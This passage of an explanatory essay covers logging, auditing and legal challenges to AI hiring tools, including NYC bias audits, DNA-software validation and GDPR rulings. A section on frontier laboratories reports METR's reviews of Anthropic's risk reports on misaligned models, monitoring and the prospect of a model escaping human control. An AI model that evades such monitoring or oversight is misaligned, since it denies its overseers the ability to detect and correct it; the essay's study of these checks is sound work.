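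- **United States.** The AI Act doesn't govern ordinary American hiring, but the comparison is useful. An applicant has 180 days to file a federal charge, or 300 where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. Federal rules require employers to keep application records for a year and, once someone files a charge, until the case ends.

Deleting logs early can hurt the employer too. Under EU equality law, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it didn't discriminate, which may be harder without the logs. But the applicant has to find those facts first, and the deleted logs may have been the best place to find them.

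The American rule is a sensible model. The employer should keep decision records for as long as a claim is possible, and suspend deletion as soon as anyone complains. CEN's draft also goes beyond six months when a possible harm is irreversible, requiring logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A lost job opportunity may well be irreversible, since the employer has usually hired someone else by the time anyone finds the mistake.

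### The unfinished logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard meant to fill in the details, covers the technical side of logging, and a companion standard from CEN links it to the AI Act. The vote on the international draft ran from November 2025 to February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had become a final draft by June 2026, while CEN's standard had only just gone out for comment. The standards catalogue gives mid-2027 as the planned publication date for both European versions. If the committees meet that date, providers of hiring tools will have about six months to apply the standards before the logging duty starts in December 2027.

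The draft describes three kinds of trigger for a log entry: ordinary operation (such as a request or an error), automated monitoring (such as a warning that applicants have changed) and human oversight (such as a recruiter overruling the tool). An entry can contain the time, source, type of event, severity and the data itself. In its documentation, the provider must justify which events the system logs and explain what happens if the log runs out of space.

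The draft uses risk to determine what to log. This is reasonable for a system that produces thousands of readings a second, but it can miss evidence of problems nobody foresaw, such as a hiring tool misreading career breaks. The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. A hiring tool can avoid most of the problem by storing each application whole, since 10,000 applications of one megabyte each take up ten gigabytes and would fit on a phone.

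### Protecting records from later changes

The people with the most reason to alter a record often have access to it. A hash chain makes alterations detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from text. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

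1. The software writes the first decision record and calculates its fingerprint, 7c1e.
2. It adds 7c1e to the second record and calculates a fingerprint of the two together, b902.
3. It adds b902 to the third record, and so on, so that each fingerprint depends on every earlier record.
4. Each night the employer sends the latest fingerprint to someone it doesn't control, such as an outside auditor.
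5. To check the records, the outsider recalculates the chain from the beginning and compares the result with the fingerprint she received.

Suppose the second record shows that an applicant scored 61 and should have passed, and a manager later changes the score to 31. The second fingerprint is no longer b902, so the third and all later fingerprints no longer match. The manager could recalculate the whole chain, which takes a computer less than a second for 10,000 records, but couldn't change the fingerprint the auditor already has. Without step 4, the chain gives little protection against an insider who can rewrite it.

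The chain doesn't prove that a record was true when the software wrote it. If a recruiter opens a CV and leaves the desk for five minutes, the chain will preserve a record that suggests five minutes of reading. It also can't reveal changes made before the nightly fingerprint goes out, or applications that the software never logged. The employer can look for missing applications by comparing totals. If 10,000 people applied and there are 9,940 records, someone has to account for the other 60.

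### Running the decision again

If the model is fixed, an outsider can rerun the tool on the stored application and see whether it gives 31 again. She needs the same model, settings and CV-reading software, so the employer or the vendor has to keep old versions for as long as the decision records are kept.

A rerun can also help show why the tool rejected someone. The outsider can fill the six-year gap with ordinary office work, change nothing else and run the tool again. If the score rises from 31 to 64, the gap was enough to cause the rejection. That is better evidence than a written explanation from a language model, which can sound convincing without describing what produced the score.

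Reruns are less reliable if the employer uses a language model hosted by another company, which may have updated or withdrawn the model since March. Such models usually choose their words partly at random, and small differences in how the servers process requests can change an answer even with the randomness turned off. Suppose ten reruns give scores from 27 to 60, with one above the cut-off of 58. If the model is unchanged, the applicant's rejection depended partly on luck, but if it may have changed, nobody can tell how much of the spread comes from chance rather than the update.

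The employer has to store the original exchange because it may never be able to recreate it. The record must include the full instructions, the job description and application as sent, any other documents the model received, the complete answer, the exact model version and the settings. The employer should also keep the rule used to turn the answer into a decision. An outsider can then at least check that the recorded answer led to the recorded outcome, as in Akhtar and Freeman's design.

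Organisations need to record every step an AI agent takes. For example, suppose an agent can use the ranking tool, a calendar and email. An applicant scores 64 and passes, then writes that she can't start until May. The agent takes this as a withdrawal and sends her a rejection. The rejection looks like any other, so an outsider would need the record of the earlier steps to see that the ranking tool had passed her.

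For each step, the employer should record the instruction, the tool the agent called, the data it sent and received, and any approval it relied on. The employer should also save a copy of anything that may change, such as that day's calendar. At twelve steps per applicant, this comes to 120,000 entries a year, so every entry needs the applicant's case number. The agent shouldn't be able to edit or switch off its log.

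### Privacy, security and trade secrets

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) notes that disclosing information to hold an organisation accountable can conflict with privacy, intellectual property and safety. Privacy is the hardest of these for the employer. The GDPR lets it keep only the personal data it needs, for no longer than it needs them, and most of the 10,000 applicants will never work there. Some CVs mention an illness or a sick relative. Recruiters may also object to having their reading timed to the second.

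The employer can justify keeping full records until the time limit for claims has passed, but not forever just because they might be needed one day. Until then, replacing names with case numbers helps protect applicants' privacy, though a CV with exact job titles and dates may still identify its owner. Once the time limit has passed, the employer can delete the applications and keep only totals, such as the number of rejections by version and cut-off. It can also promise recruiters that it will use their reading times only to check the review process, not to rank them.

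The employer can make deletion possible by storing the applications separately and putting only their fingerprints in the hash chain, because removing a record from the chain would break every later link. Before calculating each fingerprint, the software adds a long random number to the application, so that nobody can identify the contents by guessing. When an application is due for deletion, the employer deletes both it and the random number. The chain can still be verified, but the fingerprint no longer reveals anything about the applicant.

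A complete log is also an attractive target for thieves. The employer should restrict and record who reads it, and prevent recruitment staff from deleting entries. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the draft ISO/IEC standard allows outsiders access to logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. An audit firm can meet those conditions much more easily than a rejected applicant, who will usually have to rely on her separate legal right to information.

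Most of the decision record consists of the applicant's data, the employer's settings and the recruiter's actions, none of which is the vendor's secret. Vendors worry about revealing how their models work, but they can protect the rest by keeping the old version on their own servers and rerunning applications while an outsider watches, or by giving an auditor access under a confidentiality agreement. The employer should put these arrangements in the contract, including how long the vendor must keep each version, because applications can't be rerun on a version the vendor has deleted.

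## Auditing the system and the organisation

Good records let an outsider reconstruct a single rejection from last March. An auditor uses the same records to judge all 7,000 rejections together and how the employer produced them.

### What makes a check an audit

A recruiter who reads ten rejections on a quiet afternoon and tells her manager that they look fine has checked the tool, but she hasn't audited it. An audit has five parts:

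| Part | What it might be for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Criterion | At most 250 wrong rejections a year, a limit the employer set beforehand |
| Evidence | 1,000 randomly chosen rejections, of which 57 were wrong |
| Independence | The auditor didn't buy, build or run the tool and doesn't report to the head of recruitment |
| Finding | About 400 wrong rejections a year (plausibly 300 to 510), so the employer exceeds its limit |
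| Follow-up | Recruiters read all applications with long career breaks from 1 May, and the auditor takes a new sample in autumn |

As Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, an audit doesn't end with measuring performance. Someone in the organisation has to act on the result or face consequences. This follow-up is easy to forget because the written report feels like the end of the work.

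An auditor can examine a process or test a system. In a process audit, she would ask whether somebody approved the cut-off, whether the reviewers finished their training and whether the log is complete. She could find all of this in order and still miss the 400 wrong rejections. In a system test, she would re-read rejections and count the mistakes, but that alone wouldn't show her whether the employer would notice if next year's version was worse.

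Aircraft certification combines the two. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists three conditions for it: independent outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level where the fault could occur. Finding a fault in how parts work together therefore requires testing the whole aircraft. AI evaluation falls far short of this. The paper cites a survey in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. For the employer, the full system includes the software that reads CVs, the cut-off and the recruiters.

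### Internal, customer and third-party audits

The employer's audit department can do an **internal audit**. Its staff can see any file and enter any office, but they work for the same company as the people they audit.

In a **customer audit**, the employer examines the provider, as far as the contract allows. A provider with hundreds of customers won't want a separate audit for each, so it will often commission one and send them all the report. That report may cover other customers' applicants and a cut-off used by another customer.

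An outside firm does a **third-party audit**, usually for readers who have no reason to trust the employer. Certification of a management system is one example. The firm is separate from the employer, but the employer normally chooses and pays it, so a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to report favourably. The employer's board could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor itself, fixing the fee in advance and promising to publish the result whatever it is.

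### The stages of an internal audit

The best-known plan for an internal AI audit comes from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2020), several of them then at Google, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. They wrote it for companies that build their own systems and can still change them before release. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for, whom it could harm and which principles it should meet. For the employer, this is where the limit of 250 comes in.
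2. **Mapping.** They find out who builds, runs and is affected by the system, interview staff and start a list of possible failures. A recruiter might mention that she has never seen a rejected CV.
3. **Collecting artifacts.** They gather the documents that should exist, such as descriptions of the model and its training data. A missing document is itself a result.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, for example with CVs that contain career breaks, foreign degrees or unusual layouts, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
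5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles from the first stage, draw up a plan to reduce the risks and write the report.

A buyer probably won't be able to complete the third stage, because the provider holds most of the documents, but it can still carry out the other stages.

### What each kind of access reveals

Auditors often have to work with whatever access they can get.

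| Access | What the auditor can find out | What she still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the score changes when she fills a six-year gap in a test CV | How many real applicants have such gaps |
| Past applications and decisions | How many suitable people the tool rejected, and from which groups | Which part of the software caused it |
| Code and model | Which features of a CV move the score, and what changed between versions | Whether recruiters follow the ranking |
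| Staff and internal documents | That reviewers have 20 seconds per CV, or that someone ignored a warning | Whether people's accounts are accurate |

Querying a system can be enough to show that a problem exists. But in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits also need access to the model's inner workings and to information about how its developers built it and how people use it. For a deployer, the system's past decisions are probably the most valuable information, because they show what happened to real applicants.

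### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). An employer that uses an automated tool to hire or promote must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

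The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members who pass. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose the employer's 10,000 applicants include 6,000 from one group, of whom 1,980 pass, and 4,000 from another, of whom 1,020 pass.

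- Larger group: 1,980 ÷ 6,000 = 33%
- Smaller group: 1,020 ÷ 4,000 = 25.5%
- Impact ratio: 25.5 ÷ 33 = 0.77

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The employer's ratio is just below 0.8 and would reach it if 36 more people from the smaller group passed. With groups this large, chance alone could move the ratio between about 0.72 and 0.82, so the gap between the groups is real, but it isn't certain that the tool's true ratio is below 0.8.

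Local Law 144 doesn't set that threshold or any other. The employer has to publish the 0.77 but may then keep using the tool. The audit has evidence, some independence and a number, but no pass criterion, so the auditor can't report that the tool passed or failed. She also decides a good deal for herself, because the city's rules leave open how she gets access to the algorithm, what evidence she collects and how she interprets it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

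Small groups cause a different difficulty, because their ratios are imprecise. If an ethnic category has 40 applicants, of whom 9 pass, and the highest rate among the ethnic groups is again 33%, the category's rate is 22.5% and its ratio is 0.68. That looks worse than 0.77, but the plausible range from sampling error alone is roughly 0.3 to 1.07. Three more passes would have raised the ratio to 0.91.

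The law lets auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the people in the data, so they could omit this category, at 0.4%, from the summary. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that auditors often left out Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants in this way. An auditor could instead combine several years of data, or publish the ratio with its range.

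### What the impact ratio leaves out

The ratio measures who passes, and it takes no account of who should have passed. The same 0.77 could come from two very different tools. Both of these pass 3,000 people and wrongly reject 400:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants in the larger group | 1,880 | 1,680 |
| Wrongly rejected | 270 (14%) | 100 (6%) |
| Suitable applicants in the smaller group | 920 | 1,120 |
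| Wrongly rejected | 130 (14%) | 300 (27%) |
| **Impact ratio** | **0.77** | **0.77** |

Tool A misses suitable people at the same rate in both groups, while Tool B misses more than a quarter of the suitable people in the smaller group. An employer could also bring either tool up to 0.8 by passing 36 unsuitable people from the smaller group, which would not help any applicant who was wrongly rejected.

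The law doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and it has no category for a parent returning to work after six years. For tools that produce scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median. This employer passes only the top 30%, so two groups could score above the median at the same rate but pass the employer's cut-off at very different rates.

Applicants who don't state their sex or race can also make a large difference. Gerchick and colleagues show this by calculating what would happen if they all belonged to one group. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.8. If another 20 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the ratio would fall to 0.67 if none of them passed and rise to 1 if they all did. The published ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either a clear disadvantage for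 women or none.

Auditors run into these problems too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to automate the New York audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they list data requirements, the choice of demographic categories and the reliability of the data among the difficulties.

### What the law achieved

In the study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, only 267 of the employers had an open job under the city's jurisdiction when a student looked, and 14 of those had posted an audit, which is still about 5%.

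A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, that it uses no tool the law covers, or that its lawyers found a way to avoid the requirement, so the evidence doesn't show that 95% broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this ambiguity "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether that describes its hiring, and nobody outside can check. Even if two companies use the same software, the law may require only one to have an audit.

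The invented employer would struggle to find one, because nobody there reads the rejected CVs. If it asked recruiters to glance at each CV, it could start to argue that the score was only one factor among several.

Employers have good reasons to look for such arguments, because someone who sues for discrimination can use a published ratio of 0.6, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day. Employers with bad results are the most likely to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, which could help explain why 96% of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Some employers stopped using the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). It isn't known whether their applicants did better without the software.

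Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Without the law, the public would not have known the results. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the 96%, because a single report can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be low for an audit to count towards the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

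The quality of the audits was often poor. Among the problems Gerchick and colleagues found were these:

- In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. If all the missing people belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that the missing people resemble the rest, the figure is 28%.
- In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the law prescribes.
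- Some auditors used invented test data. One set of applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results had nothing to do with the tool.
- Auditors may pool data from many employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains few of its own applicants, or none.
- One auditor awarded passes even where most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published case in which that auditor had failed anyone.

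The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

In a December 2025 audit, DiNapoli, the State Comptroller who audited New York's AI inventories, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. They also criticised how the city handled complaints. Enforcement depends on complaints, and applicants seldom know that a tool has ranked them.

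The Comptroller's audit compared the city's work with its legal duties, re-examined the same companies and made 13 recommendations. The city has promised to adopt most of them, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Nobody has yet measured whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues think that employers' discretion makes it impossible to tell.

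### DNA software that met the standard

Jin and colleagues show how a detailed standard, an obvious remedy for weak audits, can also fail. They studied software that American crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA, such as a swab from a shoe that several people have worn. The software compares the mixture with a suspect's DNA and produces a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed than if she didn't. An analyst must first enter an estimate of how many people's DNA is in the sample.

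Each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases. A 2020 standard called ASB 018 sets requirements for these tests, which are meant to show which kinds of sample the laboratory can analyse reliably, so that nobody uses the software on other kinds. Federal courts have excluded results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested, and one court counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the evidence.

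Jin and colleagues obtained five test reports from four laboratories on versions of a program called STRmix. They read each requirement of the new standard as generously as they could and concluded that all five reports could count as compliant. Three of the reports were older than the standard, and a fourth came later but didn't mention it. These laboratories could therefore have met the standard without changing what they already did.

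The reports fell short of the standard's purpose at every stage:

- **What they tested.** Two laboratories gave the software the true number of people in the sample, which no analyst knows in a real case. In another laboratory's tests, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of the software's errors followed from that.
- **What they expected.** No laboratory clearly defined acceptable performance in advance. One found false negatives of up to 16% and false positives of up to 1.3% and wrote that the software had performed "as expected".
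- **How hard they looked.** All five measured accuracy only on samples from one person, the easiest kind, although the standard also names simple two-person mixtures as suitable.
- **What they concluded.** Laboratories described errors as "not unexpected" or wrote that a trained analyst would notice them, without testing whether analysts do. None of the five used the errors to rule out any type of sample.
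- **Who did the work.** Some reports carried the developer's copyright, and one laboratory stated that the developer had supplied the summary and data.

Jin and colleagues attribute these gaps to the standard's wording. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and a laboratory can do both in a single written paragraph. It defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications" but does not require anyone to write them down.

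The five reports may not be typical of the 91 American laboratories that the developer counts among its users. The study's reading was deliberately generous, so a strict inspector might have failed some of the five. Two of the study's authors also testify as experts in cases that involve this kind of software. Even so, anyone can look up the standard's wording and see how it differs from a usable requirement. If the employer's policy told auditors to "consider wrong rejections", almost any report would comply, whereas "re-read at least 1,000 randomly chosen rejections and fail the tool if the estimate exceeds 250" would leave auditors much less room for interpretation.

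### An employment agency from end to end

The New York audits and the DNA tests concentrated on software, whereas *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a whole hiring process. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses a search platform called TalentClue to find candidates for local employers. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who chooses search terms and runs the search. The platform returns matching profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice.

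The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. The overall result looked fair, as women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance.

The picture changed when Galdón-Clavell divided the data by type of job. These are the shares of women and men who reached a shortlist:

| Type of job | Women | Men | Ratio |
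|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Minimum salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Minimum salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

In jobs paying less than €15,000 there was no significant gap. Women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77 compared with men of the same age. In 15 of 20 sectors, the agency matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than those it matched men to. People aged 55 and over, 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, were missing from the data entirely. The audit couldn't establish whether the agency had never reached them or someone had removed them from the dataset.

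It couldn't establish the cause of the other gaps either, even though five years of data showed who got onto shortlists. The vendor didn't tell the agency or the auditors how TalentClue matches and ranks people. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so. The agency also kept no record of search terms, the profiles that a search left out or analysts' reasons for their choices.

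The data didn't include candidates' qualifications or experience, so some of the gaps may reflect differences between applicants. The figure for non-binary candidates, whose shortlisting rate was less than a third of men's, is based on only 285 entries. The paper reports that gender information is missing from 24% of records, but it also reports more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together would be nearly all of the data. Both can be right only if the 24% refers to something other than entries, such as candidate profiles.

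Galdón-Clavell, who founded the audit firm Eticas, argues that a New York-style audit would have cleared this system. That is plausible, but her comparison is based on who was hired, and the agency doesn't systematically collect data on employers' decisions. A New York auditor would have looked at whom the tool selected, and the agency had no record of the people the tool left out.

Her results over time also show how annual audits can mislead. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. An auditor who looked only at 2022 might have missed the serious problem that an audit in 2017 would have reported.

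### Audits of AI laboratories

The developers of the most advanced AI models have begun to let outsiders review their risk assessments. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that monitoring would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. From these and other claims, the company concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

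In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that the company had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

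This agreement is therefore worth less with every new model. If limited capability keeps the risk low, a more capable model removes the main reason for the conclusion, even if the safeguards don't change.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but removed nothing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a year earlier, also drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

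In November METR published a review and an assessment, both based on much greater access. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Readers can see all of the October review, which rests on a single company document, but they mostly have to take on trust the far better evidence behind the November assessment.

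Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building where some of those employees also work. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. The last point is the hardest to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its inspectors in this way. Still, close ties haven't prevented METR from disagreeing openly with Anthropic. In May 2026 it published its opinion that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about automated research.

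An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

A legal duty doesn't supply the audit criteria, though. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor in 2028 could check whether a developer followed its own procedures, but it would be much harder to establish whether those procedures make the model safe. As the example of the DNA laboratories shows, a reader can easily confuse the two.

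### Whether audits lead to change

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a bad system look trustworthy, and there is strong evidence that this happens. One vendor claimed that its New York audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the number of applicants in each group in the public version of the audit. Applicants who read such a claim are worse off than if they knew that nobody had checked the system.

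But some audits have led companies to change their software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used only query access to test commercial software that guesses people's gender from photographs, and found that it did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini retested the same three companies' software later that year and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that all three had released new versions, which cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by about 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit hadn't named had error rates of 22.5% and 31% for this group. The companies may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that publishing the companies' names and error rates had an effect.

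Students in the Netherlands receive a higher grant if they live away from their parents. For about a decade, the education agency DUO used a risk profile to decide whose address to investigate, often with a home visit. The profile gave more points to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. It didn't use ethnicity, but in June 2023 journalists reported that nearly all the students in a set of court cases over the checks had a migration background, and the government suspended the profile.

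Auditors then had to find out whether the pattern held for everyone. DUO didn't record students' origins, but the national statistics office could link the agency's files to its own data and return totals for each group. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used these totals in *Preventing Prejudice* (2024) and found that the profile had assigned students with a non-European migration background to the high-risk categories more often than other students. The minister had already apologised for indirect discrimination after an earlier investigation. In November 2024 the government announced that it would repay more than 10,000 students and set aside €61 million for this.

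Journalists deserve some of the credit because they raised the alarm. But a few dozen court cases could have been unrepresentative, and the audits provided figures for the whole group. Those figures came from linking two sets of government records, which also avoided the gaps in the New York data, where auditors relied on what applicants chose to state. The criterion came from Dutch discrimination law, and the minister had the power to stop the checks and return the money.

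A private employer can arrange some of this before it hires an auditor. It could agree in writing that, if the estimate exceeds 250, it will suspend the ranking tool within 30 days, publish the finding and re-read the applications the tool rejected. If management won't sign this agreement before the result is known, the auditor should question the purpose of the audit.

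## The legal right to contest an automated decision

An auditor who re-reads 1,000 of the employer's 7,000 rejections can identify the 57 suitable people in that sample, but about 340 others in the remaining 6,000 stay rejected and unidentified. Anyone among them who suspects a mistake has to challenge their own rejection. In the EU, the main law that lets them do this is Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions made without human involvement.

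### Article 22, element by element

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Despite this wording, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a ban, so an organisation can break the law even if nobody objects. The ban covers an outcome that meets three conditions:

- **It is a decision about a person.** The court reads "decision" broadly, and calculating a score can be enough.
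- **It is based solely on automated processing.** This includes profiling, which means using someone's data to evaluate or predict something about her, such as how well she would do a job.
- **It has a legal or similarly significant effect.** Cancelling a benefit has a legal effect. Rejecting a job applicant usually doesn't change her legal position, but the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a similarly significant effect.

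The employer's 7,000 rejections meet all three conditions, since nobody reads them.

An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because an applicant who has to agree in order to be considered hasn't agreed freely. No law authorises this employer's tool, so the employer has to argue that automated rejection is necessary for entering into employment contracts.

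EU regulators' guidance, last revised in 2018, accepts this argument for a business that gets tens of thousands of applications for one position, if it can't practically find suitable candidates without automated sifting. The invented employer gets 10,000 applications a year for all its office jobs. Its staff could read them all in 833 hours, about half of a full-time post. That would be expensive but practical, so the employer's present use of the tool may well be unlawful.

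An employer that relies on a contract or on consent must offer safeguards that at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. She can get a person involved, tell that person about the part-time bookkeeping the software missed, and ask for a different outcome. The employer must normally respond within a month, but Article 22 doesn't specify how senior the reviewer must be or what evidence the reviewer must look at. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must contain its own safeguards.

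### Why "solely" decides most cases

If a recruiter properly considers an application and rejects it, Article 22 doesn't apply, even if the tool's score influenced her. Organisations therefore have a strong reason to put a person somewhere in the process, and many disputes are about whether that person played a real part in the decision.

The 2018 guidance requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision to consider all the relevant data. A Dutch court applied a similar test in the case of four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated after its systems flagged possible fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber failed to demonstrate meaningful human intervention for three of them. The company hadn't heard the drivers, and it hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change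 the result.

The share of the machine's decisions that reviewers confirm is a poor guide to how involved they are. Perfect reviewers at the invented employer would confirm 6,600 of the 7,000 rejections, or 94%. The imperfect reviewers from the earlier calculation overturn 120 wrong rejections and 132 correct ones, so they confirm 6,748, or 96%. A court could learn much more from how long reviewers spent on each case, what they saw and what reasons they gave.

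### SCHUFA: a score can be the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and others. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that only its customers made decisions.

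The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the scoring company's customer, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, performing or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the company that could explain it would have had no duty to do so. It left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

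The judgment means that having a person sign off at the end of a process protects a deployer less than it seems to. The ruling can also make the supplier of a score responsible. A hiring-tool vendor that keeps its own scores on job seekers and sells them to many employers is in a position much like SCHUFA's. If the vendor only runs the software on the employer's behalf and under its instructions, the employer remains responsible.

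The court didn't define "strongly". A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly draws strongly on the score, but it's less clear whether recruiters who overrule a tool one time in ten do the same. Hiding the scores from reviewers would make it harder to argue that the reviewers had drawn strongly on them, and it also reduces overreliance.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what explanation is owed

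An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet didn't sufficiently explain the assessment to her, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 (case C-203/22).

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice held that the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because most people couldn't understand either. It may be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. The court linked this right to the right to contest a decision under Article 22, since someone who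 doesn't understand a decision can't contest it effectively.

Dun & Bradstreet had also cited trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. The court held that an organisation can't simply refuse on this ground. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The court also found that an Austrian rule generally denying access where it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

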